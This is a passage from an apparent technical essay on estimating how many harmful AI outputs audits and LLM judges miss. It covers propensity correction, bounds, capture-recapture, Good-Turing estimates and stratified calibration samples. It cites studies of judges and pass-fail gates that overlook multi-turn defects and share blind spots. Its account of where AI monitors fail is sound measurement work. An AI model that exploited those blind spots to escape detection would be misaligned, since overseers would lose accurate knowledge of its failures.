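Whole kinds of failure can also be missing from the file even when the propensity is above zero. Suppose the 120 subtle failures belong to 12 kinds, with 10 failures of each. At a propensity of 0.05, each kind has an expected 0.5 records, so the chance that it has no record is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. On average, about seven of the 12 kinds are missing. This doesn't bias the estimate, since each recorded subtle failure counts as 20. But to use that weight, the analyst would have to know the propensity even for kinds of failure that nobody had thought of before the audit. The analyst can't tell from a single record of a new kind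 whether auditors catch such failures half the time or one time in twenty.

### Labels that go missing together

In extreme classification, Prakash and colleagues use the term *systematic missing labels* for cases where every positive that depends on some piece of knowledge is absent from the data. Their example is a search engine trained on clicks. A page about genes is relevant to the query "what is an exon?" because exons are parts of genes. But if the engine never shows that page to people who ask about exons, nobody can click on it, and the connection stays missing from the data no matter how long the engine collects clicks.

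They prove that nobody can recover such labels from the training data under three simplifying assumptions:

- The knowledge can't be worked out from the text of the queries and pages.
- The pieces of knowledge are independent of one another.
- Whether a page is relevant to a query depends on exactly one piece of knowledge.

Suppose that every query-page pair whose relevance depends on fact k has a blank label. The labels in the data then depend only on the other facts. Since k is independent of those, neither the data nor a model trained only on them contains any information about whether a new pair that depends on k is relevant. Propensity weights don't change this, because they can only multiply existing positive labels.

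The false citations in the example are similar. The reviewers leave every answer with a false citation unmarked, along with nearly all the answers whose citations are real. Reweighting the 46 records can't identify or count the false citations. The proof is less conclusive for a real audit, since Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't fully hold in practice. A classifier might find an answer with a false citation if that answer happens to resemble a recorded failure in other ways.

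They also derive a lower limit on the share of relevant labels that go missing in this way. It uses the same calculation as for the 12 kinds of subtle failure, where a rare kind has no records with a probability of roughly exp(−expected records). More data makes any particular fact less likely to be absent, but if new facts keep appearing as the dataset grows, the data will always miss some. The same could happen with failures if new kinds keep appearing as people find new uses for a model.

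Their experiments compared propensity weights with SKIM, a method that adds outside knowledge. SKIM uses a small language model to suggest matches missing from the training data, based on background text such as the contents of a web page. The table shows recall within the top 100 suggestions for a labelling program called Renée.

| Training method | Matching searches to web pages | Matching Wikipedia titles to categories |
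|---|---|---|
| Original data | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| Propensity weights | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| SKIM | 52.4% | 28.3% |

The weights came from Jain and colleagues' formula, so they may have done so poorly because the propensities were inaccurate. The search results also rest on only 88 test queries. But even exact propensities added little in the simulation described earlier. The categories outside the search model's top 200 had a propensity of zero, so no weight could restore them.

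An incomplete test set would have hidden this advantage. Using another labelling program, Prakash and colleagues scored the methods on Wikipedia titles whose labels had the same gaps as the training data. The methods without outside knowledge had a recall of about 43%, and SKIM had 37.6%. On the complete labels, SKIM was more than 8 points ahead of its closest competitor. An audit team could make the same mistake if it tests a new auditor against the old record, because correct marks on failures that everyone else missed would look false.

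### An LLM judge that missed most defects

A judge can have a propensity of zero for an important group of failures even if it notices many of them. In Zhang and colleagues' study of an ordering agent, for example, human reviewers checked the pass-or-fail gate by reading the full conversations, including the agent's tool calls. In one batch they confirmed nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In the batch of 100 conversations described earlier, the gate caught none of the 23 defects (interval 0% to 14%).

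Most of the problems the judge missed span several turns of a conversation. Zhang and colleagues roughly rated its ability to catch each kind of problem, but did not measure propensities. They rated it medium for an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, because a single message is enough to reveal either. They rated it low for items that the agent only imagined adding to the cart, and very low for mistakes in handling a customer's confirmation. The rating was close to none for a case where a customer asked about caffeine and then said "confirm my order", and the agent lost track of which order that was.

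In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge can detect the danger only by comparing the allergy with the items in the cart. The judge filed its note on this case under the brand voice category, along with nearly all its other notes about carts and confirmations.

The propensity therefore depends on what counts as a record. It is zero for quality problems if only the gate's verdict counts, because the gate doesn't use the judge's scores. It would probably be much higher if someone read the judge's notes, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often the notes were wrong.

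A gate can record many failures and still miss an entire group of them. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, always because the agent had returned no response. In another 144, the agent responded and the judge noted a quality problem, but the gate passed them all. An analyst could divide the 121 failures by any propensity and still learn nothing about the quality problems, because the gate recorded none of them.

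When the gate fails no conversations, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that only independent human data can then put a limit on the true rate. In another of their examples, a gate fails 10% of conversations. If its sensitivity is between 18% and 22% and its specificity is between 95% and 100%, the formula's estimate of the true rate ranges from 29% to 56%.

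They present these figures only as an illustration, because they assumed the specificity. Their sensitivity is also measured in the wrong units for the formula. It is the share of recurring problems that the gate caught, so a problem that affects two conversations counts as much as one that affects forty. The formula requires the share of defective turns or conversations that the gate caught, whichever the recorded rate counts. Sampling error alone would make the correction very imprecise. The interval for the sensitivity runs from 6% to 55%, so the analyst might have to multiply the recorded rate by anything from 1.8 to 16.

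The study covers one agent for one coffee brand in Singapore, and its counts are small. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, and human reviewers probably missed some too. The conversations came from a test program that produced many long and complicated orders, which the gate handles worst. The undercount could therefore be smaller with real customers, but the gate still wouldn't use the judge's quality scores.

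### Reporting a range

An analyst who can't measure the average propensity may still be able to defend limits on it. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used this approach to estimate coronavirus infections early in the pandemic. If every failure has a propensity between e_min and e_max, the average must lie in that range too. With a recorded rate of r and no false marks, the prevalence θ satisfies

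r / e_max ≤ θ ≤ r / e_min

The propensity can vary, and the analyst doesn't need to know the mix of failures. Stoye notes that tests may be less sensitive for infected people without symptoms, and the limits still hold if the range allows for this lower sensitivity.

In the running example, suppose that every kind of failure has a propensity of at least 0.05 and that e_max is 1. The 46 records then imply between 46 and 920 failures per 100,000 outputs. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between about 34 and 1,220.

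The upper limit depends on the minimum propensity. A minimum of 0.1 would give an upper limit of 460 failures, and a minimum of 0.01 would give 4,600. With no minimum, any of the 99,954 unmarked outputs could be harmful, so the records give no useful upper limit.

The minimum really only has to hold for the average. Suppose that up to a share u of the failures have a propensity of zero and the rest have at least e_min. The upper limit becomes

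r / ((1 − u) e_min)

If up to half of the failures could be invisible to the auditors, the limit of 920 doubles to 1,840. The analyst has to state and defend a value for u, because it can't be estimated from the audit file.

Setting a separate range for the chance of recording each kind of failure can narrow the estimate. If overt failures have a 0.4 to 0.6 chance of being recorded, 40 records imply 67 to 100 overt failures. If subtle failures have a 0.05 to 0.2 chance, 6 records imply 30 to 120 subtle failures. The total is 97 to 220, before allowing for sampling error and any unknown kinds of failure.

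Assuming limits on the share of unmarked outputs that are harmless can put failures into the estimate that nobody observed. Stoye criticizes an earlier analysis by Manski and Molinari for a similar choice. They assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative coronavirus tests were correct, so at least 10% of the people who tested negative had to be infected. Even if every test had been negative, their estimate for the people tested couldn't have fallen below 10%. In an audit, assuming that 99% to 99.9% of unmarked outputs are harmless adds between 100 and 1,000 failures per 100,000 unmarked outputs, even if the model never produces a harmful one.

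The range also gets much wider if auditors review only a non-random part of the traffic. Stoye's upper limit then counts every unreviewed output as harmful. If auditors review only the 10% of outputs that users report, the upper limit is at least 90%, whatever they find. The analyst can lower it by assuming that harmful outputs are at least as likely as harmless ones to be reviewed. That assumption could fail if people who ask for harmful outputs don't report them.

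For coronavirus tests, Stoye took a sensitivity range of 0.7 to 0.95 from earlier work that drew on the medical literature. Even the weakest of the new limits were narrow enough to show, by mid-April 2020, that the infection fatality rate in Italy was well above that of influenza. A minimum sensitivity of 0.05 for an audit is much harder to justify. One of Li's judges rejected only 5% of one agent's failed patches, and the gate in Zhang and colleagues' study couldn't record quality problems at all.

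## Can overlapping audits count the failures that all of them missed?

Stoye's upper limit depends on a minimum propensity that someone has to justify. A second audit of the same outputs might make it possible to measure the propensity instead, because the overlap between the two records shows how often one audit catches what the other found. Ecologists count animals this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They mark the fish they catch in a lake, put them back, and check what share of a later catch is marked. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects their inspections missed, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* by Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026).

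### Using one audit to measure another

Suppose audits A and B review the same outputs without seeing each other's marks. A records n_A failures, B records n_B, and m failures are in both records. If B's records are a fair sample of all failures, the share of them that A also recorded, m/n_B, estimates A's propensity. Dividing A's records by that propensity gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the number of failures:

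N̂ = n_A / (m/n_B) = n_A n_B / m

This is propensity correction with a single propensity, which the analyst now gets from the overlap.

If each audit in the running example had a 0.23 probability of catching any given failure, each would record 46 failures on average, and both would record the same 200 × 0.23² = 10.58 of them. The estimate would then be 46 × 46/10.58 = 200.

The formula is unstable when the overlap is small, and it divides by zero when there is none. Chapman's version fixes the division by zero and reduces the bias in small samples:

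N̂ = (n_A + 1)(n_B + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Its estimated variance is

(n_A + 1)(n_B + 1)(n_A − m)(n_B − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies Chapman's formula to two text classifiers that searched the same 2,000 prediction markets. One flagged 49 markets, the other flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 91 markets of the kind the classifiers were looking for, including those both missed. The 95% interval is 78 to 104, and the estimate is about 4.5% of the sample.

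If two audits record 46 failures each, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 200 failures and the standard error is about 44. The standard error was 29 for a single audit with a known propensity. It is larger here because the propensity is estimated from only ten shared failures.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The population must not change between the two captures, every member must have the same chance of capture, the captures must be independent, and every member must be identified correctly. Two audits of the same saved batch easily meet the first assumption, but the other three are much harder to meet.

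### Two audits with the same weakness

Suppose two audits each have the actual propensities of the running example, 0.5 for overt failures and 0.05 for subtle ones. On average, each audit finds 46 failures, and the two share 80 × 0.5² = 20 overt failures and 120 × 0.05² = 0.3 subtle ones. The estimate is then 46 × 46/20.3, or about 104, while the true number is 200.

The overlap is too large because both audits find the same easy failures. A's apparent propensity is 20.3/46, or 0.44, the same inflated figure that a new review of the recorded failures gave earlier. Together the audits record about 72 different failures. The formula adds 32 for the failures both missed, but the real number is 128.

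The estimate can also be too high. Suppose A is unchanged, but B catches half of the subtle failures and one in twenty of the overt ones. B then records 64 failures, only 5 of which A also recorded, and the estimate rises to 589.

| Audit A | Audit B | Expected records | Shared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all kinds equally | Catches all kinds equally | 46 and 46 | 10.6 | 200 |
| Better at overt failures | Catches all kinds equally | 46 and 46 | 10.6 | 200 |
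| Better at overt failures | Better at overt failures | 46 and 46 | 20.3 | 104 |
| Better at overt failures | Better at subtle failures | 46 and 64 | 5 | 589 |

Two overlapping audits can be used to estimate how many failures both missed if they work independently and at least one is equally likely to catch every failure. This is a good reason to spend money on a careful review of a random sample rather than on another ordinary audit.

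Estimating overt and subtle failures separately would work in principle, since 40 × 40/20 gives 80 overt failures and 6 × 6/0.3 gives 120 subtle ones. But in about three out of four pairs of audits, no subtle failure appears in both records. If each audit found six subtle failures, Chapman's formula then gives an estimate of 48 instead of 120.

A third audit helps a little because it lets an analyst allow for dependence between each pair of audits. The analyst still has to assume that there is no further interaction among all three. If all three audits have the weakness in the running example, this more flexible estimate is about 121 failures. More audits of the same kind improve the estimate slowly, and the analyst can't test the remaining assumption with the audits alone.

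LLM judges from different companies can also share weaknesses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. These weren't harm judgments, so the correlation could differ in an audit. If two audits with a propensity of 0.23 had misses correlated this strongly, the estimate in the running example would be about 87.

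In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an LLM reviewer read 110 programs known to be defective, all of which had passed the tests the reviewer could see but failed hidden ones. In eight readings, the reviewer flagged 33 of the programs, 17 of them only once. A curve fitted to these results levels off at about 35 programs, although Dong calls this an extrapolation because the eighth reading still found new ones. The first-order jackknife, a standard estimator for repeated surveys, adds 7/8 of the 17 programs flagged once to the 33 flagged in total, which gives about 48. Both estimates are far below the actual 110. When Dong added other models and an extra instruction, forty readings flagged 78 of the programs.

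Extra readings also brought false alarms. The first twenty, from three model families, flagged 36% of a set of correct programs, so some flags on the defective programs may have been for the wrong reason. Those twenty readings missed 57 defective programs. Two model raters judged that 44 of these failed on behaviour that the written specification didn't settle, so it may not have been reasonable to expect reviewers to find them. If auditors work from a vague definition of harm, they may well all overlook the same cases for the same reason, even if there are many auditors.

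### False records and failed matches

False marks distort the overlap estimate more than they distort ordinary propensity correction. Suppose both audits have a constant propensity of 0.23, and each also independently marks 0.1% of the harmless outputs. Each audit's total rises to about 146 marked outputs, but the overlap barely changes because the audits rarely mark the same harmless output. The estimate becomes almost 2,000 failures, ten times the true number, whereas dividing one audit's 146 marked outputs by 0.23 gave 634.

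Takamatsu and colleagues measured this error by comparing a text search with a complete index of how the parts of a computer-checked proof use one another. When one list is complete and correct, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is too high by a factor of 1/precision, where precision is the share of the other list that is correct. For a search with a precision of 82%, the estimate was 1.22 times the true number of links, even though the search found only 16% of them. Ecologists have the same problem with genetic samples, because a misread sample can be counted as a new animal that is never caught again.

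Failing to recognize a match also inflates the estimate. If an analyst overlooks half of the true matches, m halves and the estimate doubles. Matches are easy to recognize when both audits mark individual outputs, because each output can have an ID number. They are harder to recognize when the audits describe kinds of failure in their own words. *PROBE* (2026), a test of bug-finding agents, first compares two bug reports on six measures of similarity, then asks an LLM whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. An audit that counts causes would need a similar procedure, and any errors in it would affect the estimate.

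### Two annotators and 80 conversations

In the study of the ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 80 conversations independently, using the same codebook and without seeing the LLM judge's output. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 15 × 9/8, or 16.9, and Chapman's formula gives 16.8. The annotators found 16 between them, so by either estimate they missed about one.

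That looks like a nearly complete review, but it depends on very few cases. The estimated number missed is

(found only by A × found only by B)/(found by both) = 7 × 1/8 = 0.9

Just one conversation appeared only on the shorter list. According to Zhang and colleagues, seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed, so the eighth may have been a false alarm. If the false alarm was the conversation found only on the shorter list, the estimated total falls to 15 and the estimated number missed by both annotators falls to zero.

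Now suppose 20 more conversations contain a defect that neither annotator can see. For example, the agent might state the wrong caffeine content for a drink, and neither annotator knows the right figure. The counts of 15, 9 and 8 stay the same, so the estimate is still about 17, while the true number is at least 36. The estimate therefore covers only the defects that these two people, with this codebook, had some chance of finding.

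An analyst can test how much the estimate depends on assuming independence by choosing an odds ratio Γ. This is the odds that B records a failure that A recorded, divided by the odds that B records one that A missed. The number missed by both is then Γ times the formula's figure. In the running example, Γ is about 4, which raises that figure from 32 to the correct 128. For the 80 conversations, the same Γ would raise the estimate from 17 to between 19 and 20. But the analyst can't estimate Γ from the two lists, and no value of Γ can correct a figure of zero, because multiplying it by Γ still gives zero.

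### Counting actions that no log recorded

Capture-recapture can work well when two lists miss things for unrelated reasons. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents, whose logs lose entries when software fails. An action here is a tool call that changes something or sends data out. A separate ledger recorded every action but was not used to make the estimates, so Theodoro could compare them with the true count.

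In the live test, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions. An action could appear in any of three records: the telemetry the programs sent, the access log of the server that received the call, and the end state, meaning what the system contained after the run, plus any messages it had sent. In the primary condition, Theodoro shut down the relays for the telemetry and the access log simultaneously and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in none of the three records.

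The estimator treats the telemetry and the access log as a single list and compares it with the end state. It uses the Lincoln-Petersen point estimate, with a wider interval to allow for entries that disappear together. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and the median error was about four actions.

Theodoro planned 300 runs and set 23 aside, most of them because of delays when the laptop running the test was asleep or on battery power. If those 23 count as failures, the interval was right in 269 of 300 runs, just under 90%, so the results don't establish that it met its 90% target. Twenty of the 23 had full records, and the interval was right for 19 of them, but Theodoro did this calculation after seeing the main results.

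Without the end state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. The same outage had removed the same actions from both the telemetry and the access log, so the two records matched closely even though both were incomplete.

The end state was the least complete of the three, missing about 40% of the actions. It was useful because its gaps had a different cause, as later actions had overwritten or reversed the missing ones. It contained 59.6% of the actions that both other logs had lost and 60.4% of the rest. For an audit, a weak method that misses failures for different reasons may be more useful than a second strong reviewer who misses the same failures as the first.

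The method failed when the reasons were related. In simulations with other sessions, Theodoro made entries 1.2 times as likely to disappear if they described actions that the end state couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 18.7%. The intervals were hardly any wider, so the problem couldn't be detected from the output. When the simulation was repeated with different random losses, the share was 25.4%.

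A much stronger dependence was less misleading. At 1.8 times the normal loss, 90.7% of the intervals contained the true count, but they were about 1,900 actions wide on average, compared with 39 before. An analyst would see at once that such wide intervals are useless, but might trust the precise, wrong answer that the modest dependence produced.

### Six conditions, applied to a harm audit

Theodoro concludes that the count is reliable only under six conditions, and that researchers have to check them in the study design because they can't tell from the estimate when a condition fails. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true count when a condition didn't hold. The last column shows what each condition means for harm audits.

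| Condition for agent logs | Coverage without it | Equivalent in a harm audit |
|---|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action; otherwise one would use the counter | – | No automatic check can find every failure of this kind |
| Exact links between entries for the same action | 89% and 40% in two environments | Both audits identify the same output or cause in the same way |
| At least two logs list every type of action individually, and no log loses a whole batch at once | 76% with unlisted actions; 47% with lost batches | Both audits cover all of the traffic and record failures one by one |
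| One record is of a different kind | 4% | One audit uses a different method, such as running the code or looking up the dose |
| The different record shows what the logs lose together as often as it shows the rest | 19% | The different method catches the failures that readers miss as often as those they notice |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% | The interval allows for one reviewer or template causing many misses |

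The live test met all six together and didn't vary them one at a time. It also used a single setup with one short outage per run, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on other systems.

The fifth condition is the main obstacle for harm audits. An outage removes log entries whatever they contain, but a reviewer's chance of missing a failure usually depends on the failure. Using different methods isn't enough, because what one method misses must also be unrelated to what the other misses. Having a pharmacist check every dose is a different method from reading answers for tone, but if the pharmacist caught nine in ten misplaced decimal points and only half of the answers urging an overdose, the estimate would still be wrong, this time too high.

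According to Theodoro, two other projects from 2026 bring capture-recapture closer to AI audits. Daishiro Hirashima used it to estimate how complete an LLM's security audit of a web application is, treating each way of examining the application as a separate capture. Parit Kansal used LLM judges to count labelling errors and got valid intervals, but they were too wide to improve on a raw count. Such wide intervals are probably normal when an estimate allows for dependence and the records are few.

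### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

A single audit also gives some information about the failures it missed. If many kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, there are probably other kinds that haven't appeared at all. Alan Turing turned this idea into an estimator while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025, *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*).

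The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next record is of an unseen kind is s/n, where n is the number of records and s is the number of kinds recorded once. To see why, let p be a kind's share of all records. The expected value of s/n is

Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

and the expected total share of the unseen kinds is

Σ p(1 − p)^n

For rare kinds these are almost equal, and s/n is slightly higher on average.

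Dong's first reviewer raised about 94 flags on defective programs in eight readings, and 17 of those programs had only one flag. If each program is treated as a kind, the chance that the next flag is on a new program is 17/94, or about 18%. At about 12 flags per reading, a ninth reading should find about two new programs. That is a sensible forecast for the same reviewer, but 77 defective programs were still unflagged after the eight readings.

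A small audit can't estimate this chance precisely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true value. For 46 records and 95% confidence, the margin is 77 percentage points. Getting it down to 10 points would take about 2,600 records. Approximate intervals are much narrower. If no kind has appeared exactly once, the Poisson interval that Chang and colleagues describe runs from zero to about 3.7/n, which is 8% for 46 records.

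Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply s/n to software releases. They treat each report from a test user as a random encounter with a defect, and argue that the probability of encountering an undiscovered defect matters more than the number of defects left. Ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in page.

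Their bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but s/n was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples. A developer who wants a limit that is rarely too low needs to add a margin for sampling error.

The quantity also differs from prevalence. A model that made the same harmful mistake in every answer would have a prevalence of 100%, but its s/n would soon fall to zero. A model that almost never failed could have an s/n of 1 if each of its few recorded failures was of a different kind.

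Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also require data on what users encountered, such as crash reports. Users may not notice a wrong dose in a fluent answer as readily as they notice a crash. The earlier version of the running example has 12 kinds of subtle failure, with 10 failures of each. On average, about 3.6 of those kinds have exactly one record. If the overt failures belong to a few kinds with many records each, s/n is 3.6/46, or about 8%, which is the chance that the auditors' next record is of a new kind. But about 73 of the 200 failures, or 36%, belong to kinds that the auditors haven't recorded.

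If we count every output as a draw, with "unmarked" as one more kind, the estimated chance that an output contains a failure of an unrecorded kind is 3.6 per 100,000. The true chance is about 73 per 100,000, twenty times as high, because auditors record only one in twenty of the subtle failures.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses the same reasoning to estimate how often a deployed system will encounter situations for which it has too little data. The same method could be applied to kinds of prompt to estimate how much of ordinary use an audit has barely covered, without anyone having to notice a harm. It would not give a failure rate for those prompts.

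## How much independent re-review does a trustworthy correction need?

Two overlapping audits can show how many failures both missed if one of them is equally likely to catch every failure. An analyst can come close to meeting this condition by giving a random sample of the unmarked outputs to better reviewers, such as pharmacists who check every dose. A sample drawn with known probabilities and reviewed to a higher standard is called a calibration sample.

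### Reviewing a random sample of the blanks

Chance alone determines which outputs enter a calibration sample, so a misplaced decimal point is as likely to be in it as an answer that urges an overdose. If the auditors left N outputs unmarked and the better reviewers find m failures in a random n of them, the estimated total is

recorded failures + m × N/n

This is still a propensity correction, but the analyst now chooses the probability, n/N, instead of guessing it. The analyst also doesn't need to know the mix of overt and subtle failures.

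In the running example, 154 failures remain among 99,954 unmarked outputs, or one in 649. A review of 2,000 unmarked outputs finds about three of them. Each reviewed output represents about 50 unmarked ones, so three failures give an estimate of 150 missed failures and a total of 196, close to the true 200. But the 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the total could be from 77 to 484. About 4% of such samples contain no failures.

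To plan a larger sample, let p be the share of unmarked outputs that are harmful. The relative standard error of the estimated number of missed failures is the square root of

(1 − p)/(n p) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The second factor is the finite-population correction. It shrinks as the sample grows, because outputs that the better reviewers have already read add no uncertainty. Without it, a relative standard error of 10% would take n₀ = (1 − p)/(0.01 p), or about 64,800 reviews. With it, the number is

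n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N) ≈ 39,300

These reviews would find about 61 missed failures, 45 of them subtle.

An error of 10% on the missed failures is 15 failures, or 8% of the total of 200. If an error of 10% of the total is acceptable, about 27,800 reviews are enough. The correction applies only when counting failures in this batch. An analyst who wants the failure rate in the traffic the batch was drawn from must also allow for chance in drawing the batch. That alone moves the number of failures by about 14 in either direction. With 39,300 reviews, the combined standard error is about 21 failures.

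The reviewers should also not know which outputs the auditors passed. If their queue contains only unmarked outputs, they know that someone has already judged each one harmless and may read less carefully. Mixing in the 46 marked outputs hides the auditors' judgments and also lets the reviewers check the marks.

### Sampling likely failures more often

Nearly all of those 39,300 reviews are of harmless outputs. The analyst can avoid many of them by using a classifier or an LLM judge to identify riskier outputs and sampling those more heavily.

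Suppose a classifier picks out 10,000 of the unmarked outputs, and these contain 124 of the 154 missed failures. The other 89,954 contain 30. For a given number of reviews, the standard error is lowest when each group's share of them is proportional to

N_h √(p_h (1 − p_h))

where N_h is the size of the group and p_h is the share of it that is harmful. This gives about 1,107 for the riskier group and 1,643 for the rest, so the riskier group gets 40% of the reviews although it holds only 10% of the outputs. Reaching a standard error of 15 then takes 7,800 reviews in the riskier group and 11,600 in the other. The total of 19,400 is about half of what a simple random sample needs.

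| Reviews | Standard error, simple random sample | Standard error, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 87 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 25 |
| 19,400 | 25 | 15 |
| 39,300 | 15 | 8 |

Each failure found in the riskier group counts as 10,000/7,800, or 1.28, and each one found in the low-risk group counts as 7.75. The reviewers would find about 97 failures in the riskier group and only four in the low-risk group, but those four account for 86% of the variance. Skipping the low-risk group to save money would be a mistake, because the estimate would then leave out its 30 failures no matter how many risky outputs the reviewers read.

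Using a very small sample comes close to this mistake. With 2,000 reviews, about 1,200 go to the low-risk group, and two times in three reviewers find no failures there. The estimate then comes entirely from the riskier group, and the usual standard error formula includes no uncertainty from the low-risk group.

The analyst has to guess the numbers 124 and 30 in advance, perhaps from a pilot. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose the classifier detects every missed overt failure but does no better than chance on subtle ones. The riskier group then contains only about 51 missed failures, and the same 19,400 reviews give a standard error of 27, slightly larger than that of a simple random sample of the same size.

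Regulators could ask for this kind of measurement. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated content moderation. Literal accuracy is useless for rare harms, because auditors like those in the running example can be right about 99.8% of outputs while missing 77% of failures. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue for reporting precision and recall. Recall is the number of violations a platform acted on divided by the estimated number of all violations, so calculating it requires a prevalence estimate, which can be extremely expensive to get from a simple random sample. Their simulations show that stratified sampling with trained classifiers is much more efficient, and they try the method on part of Reddit.

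The best way to divide the groups depends on what the analyst already has. If an LLM has labelled everything, human reviews are most useful where its labels predict human ratings poorly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that unequal sampling rates save the most when, among other things, the LLM predicts human ratings much better on some dimensions than others.

Angell and colleagues use the same weighting to estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to one prompt. They sample answers from a second model that is more likely to give harmful ones, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the first model divided by its probability under the second. An answer that the second model gives 50 times as often therefore counts as 1/50 of an answer. The estimate is unbiased for any suitable second model, but a badly chosen one makes it very noisy.

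### Pinterest's daily samples

The Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe has used probability-weighted sampling every day for over a year. Their prevalence is a share of views, so a good sample should favour items that many people saw as well as items that look risky. Item j, with C_j views and a risk score s_j from Pinterest's safety models, gets the sampling weight

w_j = C_j^ν (s_j^γ + ε)

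The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect an item's chance of selection, and both equal 1 in production. The small constant ε keeps that chance above zero for every item. Items without a score, such as new uploads, get a substitute score, such as the day's median. To draw m items from tens of millions without storing them all, the system gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, divides −log(U) by the item's weight w_j, and keeps the m items with the smallest results.

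An item's chance of selection on a single draw is p_j = w_j/Σw. The estimator then weights each sampled item by the inverse of this chance:

estimated prevalence = Σ (C_j Y_j / p_j) / Σ (C_j / p_j)

where Y_j is 1 if item j violates the policy. With the production settings, C_j/p_j is proportional to 1/(s_j + ε). An item with a score of 0.9 is about nine times as likely to enter the sample as one with the same views and a score of 0.1, and counts about a ninth as much. The risk score never serves as a label, so a bad score should widen the interval without shifting the estimate.

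Dobi and colleagues tested this on 300,000 simulated items, about 0.5% of them violating, with 10,000 draws per sample. Using the risk score raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. Setting γ to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Setting γ to 4 raised the violating share to a fifth but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few low-scored items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

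Making the score much worse at separating violating items from harmless ones widened the interval by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. The effective sample size, which is commonly used to detect uneven weights, hardly changed. The number of violations found fell by more than half, so an analyst has to watch that number.

In production, the risk score raised the violating share of the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The daily samples contain 10,000 to 100,000 items, and Dobi and colleagues calculate that comparing two weeks can detect changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%. They treat this as a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are independent. Pinterest doesn't disclose the actual prevalence, so outsiders can't check the estimates.

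An LLM labels the sampled items, so the system still needs a calibration sample of its own. The relative error of the measured prevalence is f/θ − (1 − e + f), where θ is the true prevalence, e is the LLM's sensitivity and f is its chance of marking a harmless item. Missed violations can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but false marks can raise it by much more when violations are rare, so Dobi and colleagues tune the LLM's prompt mainly to avoid false marks. That priority is sound for a labeller that catches 90% of violations, but with auditors whose propensity is 0.23, missed violations alone lower the estimate by 77%.

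They send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, using the same sampling probabilities. They need to know the share of violating views that the LLM catches, and a convenient test set could mislead them. For example, if the LLM catches nine violating images with 1,000 views each and misses one with 91,000, it has caught 90% of the images but only 9% of the views.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure internally. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the LLM's bias approaches the smallest change the system should detect. At a measured prevalence of 0.2%, the first threshold is a false-positive rate of 0.02%, and reviewers would have to check 50,000 harmless items to expect ten that the LLM wrongly marked as harmful.

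### Adding a judge's labels to a few human ones

When human reviews are expensive, an analyst can have an LLM judge label the full set of outputs and have people label a small random part of it, called the calibration sample. Let q̂ be the share of the full set that the judge marks as harmful. In the calibration sample, let ĥ be the share that people mark as harmful and q̂_c the share that the judge marks as harmful.

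| Method | Estimated prevalence | Main weakness when failures are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen with estimated error rates | (q̂ − f̂)/(ê − f̂) | Small errors in f̂ become large errors in the estimate |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI) | q̂ + (ĥ − q̂_c) | The judge's false marks add noise |
| PPI++ | ĥ + λ(q̂ − q̂_c) | With no failures in the calibration sample, the estimate is zero |
| Constrained maximum likelihood | The θ that best fits all the labels, with e and f kept within limits | The limits can exclude the judge's true error rates |

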